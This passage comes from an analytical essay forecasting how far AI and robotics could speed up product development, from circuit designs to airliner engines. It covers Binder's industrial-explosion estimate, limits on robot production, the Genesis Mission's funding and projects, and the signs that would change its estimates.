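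American factories have fit this pattern so far. Plants that adopted AI before 2022 tended to become less productive at first. But people did all the work of installing and adapting that software. AI agents can now do some of that work, and if they learn to do most of it, the gains will probably arrive sooner than several decades from now. Other delays would remain. For example, a factory owner whose ten-year-old press still works has little reason to replace it, however good the new software is.

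### Would more robots mean faster engineering?

The most dramatic forecasts are about production. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which robots build factories that make more and better robots. At first AI directs human workers, then robots take over all physical work, and later nanotechnology could double the amount of physical labour in days. The forecast assumes that AI has already become far more capable, so its timing depends on when that happens.

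*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates the speed of an earlier part of this process. AGI here means AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost. Binder used US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it made its own robot workers. Output would double about every year, or in somewhat under two years after allowing for construction delays.

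Growth is so fast in this calculation because the supply of workers no longer limits how many factories can run. Today's economy consumes about four fifths of what it makes, and building many more factories would be pointless without people to run them. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour at $30 an hour would also pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of running around the clock.

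The start would be slower. Binder estimates the whole economy would need several years after AGI arrives to double its output for the first time, and electricity generation about four. He writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He considers slow adoption a minor problem by comparison, because AGI workers would join a company more like skilled employees than like a new kind of machine. In an interview for Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, he defends roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation.

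Robot makers are a long way from that pace. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production doubles about every three years on average and can't grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of high-precision reducers, a type of gearbox, limits humanoid robot production to around 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. In Binder's scenario, annual robot production reaches tens of millions within a few years, at least 20 times that limit. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand, so the limit is more likely to delay a boom than to prevent one.

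Even if Binder is right, making more goods wouldn't necessarily mean developing new ones sooner. His calculation assumes no new technology. An automated factory might build ten times as many of today's jet engines while the next engine took as long as ever to develop.

More robots would still help engineers by building prototypes and test rigs, especially where projects wait for a free rig. But in the earlier search for the thinnest seal, nine rigs took 35 days and 999 rigs took 12. That increase takes nearly seven doublings, or about seven years at Binder's rate, and makes the search only about three times faster.

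For the same reason, Binder's answer to the problem of tasks that resist automation works better for production than for development. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of people. That is a good argument about how many engines a factory can make, but 20 times as many technicians can't shorten a 150-hour endurance test.

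### What is the Genesis Mission paying for?

Faster development also depends on better data, and the US government is trying to supply some of it. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to bring AI into science and engineering. The Department of Energy (2026), which leads it, wants to double the productivity and impact of American research and engineering in ten years. That requires growth of about 7% a year, a much more modest goal than cutting a ten-year engine programme to one year.

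Much of the Genesis Mission's large headline budget is existing money or in-kind support. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to AI models and other support, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the agencies are taking the money from existing budgets, such as those of NASA and the National Science Foundation, while overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. By comparison, Prometheus was raising $12 billion in a single funding round.

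Both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's new AI and quantum office. A draft Senate bill would provide up to about $468 million for Genesis work. Darío Gil, who runs the programme, told Wilkinson that a lack of money limits what it can achieve.

Some of the proposed cuts could reduce the supply of new data. In its *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the Department of Energy requests $7.14 billion for its Office of Science, down from $8.25 billion in 2026. Computing research would be cut by only 1%, but basic energy sciences would be cut by 15%, and that program includes much of the department's work on materials and chemistry. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) reports that Gil disputes claims that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. Congress hasn't yet passed a budget for 2027, so the cuts may not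 happen.

The Department of Energy's laboratories already produce enormous amounts of data. The department's *American Science Cloud* page describes a platform that connects datasets, AI models and computers at different laboratories. One contributor is SLAC, a national laboratory in California. Its X-ray laser can generate up to 40 terabytes of data a second, according to AZoM's *SLAC'S Premier Facilities And Record-Setting Datasets Fuel DOE Genesis Mission* (2026). At that rate, the laser would produce as much data as HiLiftAeroML, the airliner dataset, contains in under two seconds.

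But the laser records atoms and electrons in motion, and engineers can't work out from that alone how long a valve seal will last. The recordings might help them understand why a battery material breaks down, which could lead to a better one. Gil also says getting the department's existing datasets ready for AI will still take a huge amount of effort.

New machines can need data that nobody has yet. *The Genesis Mission aims to accelerate fusion energy* (2026), an article from the clean-energy group CATF, warns that future fusion machines will encounter physical effects that existing datasets don't cover. One of the mission's projects will build a digital twin of a fusion device called SPARC, which is a simulation that engineers keep matched to the real machine. Once SPARC runs, its measurements can fill some of the gaps.

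The twin is among 12 larger projects that will share $159 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Another project, led by the physics laboratory Fermilab, aims to speed up the design of chips that can survive radiation and extreme cold. A third will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold. Genesis chose 297 projects in its first year.

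It has spent much less on machines that run experiments. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026) lists $30 million over three years for four robotics and autonomous-science testbeds, an average of $2.5 million a year for each. Periodic Labs raised ten times that $30 million in its first round for similar work. Factory records get less attention than laboratory data, although the US standards agency, NIST (2026), has joined the mission through its AI centres for manufacturing and critical infrastructure.

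The programme began announcing project winners only in July 2026, so there has been little time for results. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis from a US think tank, argues that 26 challenges are too many and that the department should set goals it can measure. It praises the nuclear power challenge, which aims to halve the length of reactor schedules and cut operating costs by more than half. The broader aim of doubling the impact of science is much harder to check.

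Other official targets include Gil's goals of error-correcting quantum computers by 2028 and commercially viable fusion power plants in the 2030s, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports that the programme is also expanding abroad through a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan. IFP says that China has recently taken the lead in conventional supercomputing, which produces simulation data.

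Genesis will probably help most with physics and materials, where the government owns the instruments and the data. It will do less for a foundry or a valve maker, whose most useful records belong to private companies or don't exist.

### Which gains should come first?

Products whose designs engineers can check on a computer should speed up first, and products that need a regulator's approval last. The ranges below are judgements, each with perhaps a two-in-three chance of containing the right answer. They compare the time needed to develop a new version of a familiar product with the time a similar job took in 2024. The dates are for a well-run company, so leading companies may achieve these gains sooner and many others later.

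| How engineers check the result | Example | Likely end-to-end speed-up | By about |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a computer alone | A circuit design, up to the start of manufacture | 2 to 7 times | 2029 |
| Tests lasting minutes or days | A pump housing | 1.5 to 3 times | 2030 |
| Ageing tests lasting months | A car battery | 1.2 to 1.8 times | 2033 |
| Tests that a regulator requires | An airliner engine | 1.1 to 1.7 times | 2036 |

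The first range comes from software, where AI has already made ordinary projects up to twice as fast and the rewrites best suited to it perhaps four to seven times as fast. Circuit designers can check most of their work much as programmers do, so they could plausibly see similar gains within three years. The range covers only design, so the gain for a finished chip will be smaller.

For the second range, suppose a pump housing takes six weeks to design and then needs two rounds of prototyping. Each round takes four weeks to make the prototype and one week to test it, so the whole job takes 16 weeks. If AI cuts design to one week but the team still needs both prototypes, the job takes 11 weeks, a speed-up of about 1.5. If a better design also saves one round, the job takes six weeks, a speed-up of 2.7. Metal printing or a workshop with spare capacity could increase the speed-up further.

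A car battery takes longer to develop. At roughly the middle of the earlier estimates, a team spends about ten and a half months making the material and testing cells, a year on the pilot line and two years on the carmaker's tests. Early prediction of cell life and robotic laboratories might cut the first stage by three quarters. That would reduce the total from 46.5 months to about 38.6, a speed-up of only 1.2 times. If the carmaker also trusted the predictions enough to halve its testing time, the speed-up would be about 1.75 times.

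The GE9X is a reasonable guide for the engine. It took 36 months to reach the first complete engine and another 54 to reach certification. Halving only the first stage would save 18 months and make the whole programme 1.25 times faster. If better designs and quicker fault diagnosis also cut the second stage by a third, the whole programme would be about 1.7 times faster.

The engine tests would fit into a year, so a one-year programme is physically possible. But the company would have to design and build the engines in a few months, and almost nothing could go wrong. The GE9X's durability faults make that look unlikely, which is why the fourth range ends far below Bezos's tenfold figure.

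These ranges assume that AI keeps improving but that robots don't take over most physical work before the dates in the table. If AGI arrived in 2028 and a robot boom followed, the second range would probably be much too low by the early 2030s, since robots could build prototypes day and night. The last two ranges would change less, because batteries would still take time to age and regulators would still have to accept the evidence.

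### What would change these estimates?

If a regulator certified an aircraft part after accepting AI-based analysis in place of a long physical durability test on an unfamiliar design, that would be a good reason to raise the fourth range. Permission to skip a bird-strike test would change little.

Evidence from complete engine programmes will come late. An engine that an aircraft maker chose in January 2027 would be certified in July 2034 at the GE9X's pace, or in mid-2031 if the programme went 1.7 times faster. The time until the first complete engine runs is a better early sign. If a manufacturer reaches that point in 12 months instead of 36, AI has probably sped up both design and the making of parts. If it still takes 36 months, Bezos's forecast looks much less likely for engines.

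For batteries, the clearest sign would be a carmaker approving a changed cell based on a few weeks of testing, without repeating the full life tests. The next few years of driving would show whether the prediction was right. One approval for a small change in supplier would be weak evidence, but routine approvals for new materials would justify raising the third range to perhaps two or three.

Prometheus could quickly change the second range. If outside manufacturers start using its tools, the key measure will be the time from a written requirement to a part that has passed its tests. A valve that completed this process in a month, including its wear test, would be far better evidence than a design finished in 12 hours.

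The Genesis Mission's nuclear challenge is a useful test. A reactor project that finished in half the usual time would show that AI can help even in a heavily regulated industry, though outsiders would need to check how much of the speedup came from changes in the rules. The SPARC project could provide an answer sooner if its team publishes the digital twin's predictions before each experiment and the measurements afterwards.

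Robot production is the simplest sign of whether the industrial explosion has begun. If output starts doubling every year instead of every three, and factories run largely without people, Binder's forecast becomes much more believable. If most engineering companies use AI agents every day by 2030 but a new pump still takes them as long as it did in 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades would look about right, and the first two ranges in the table would be too high.
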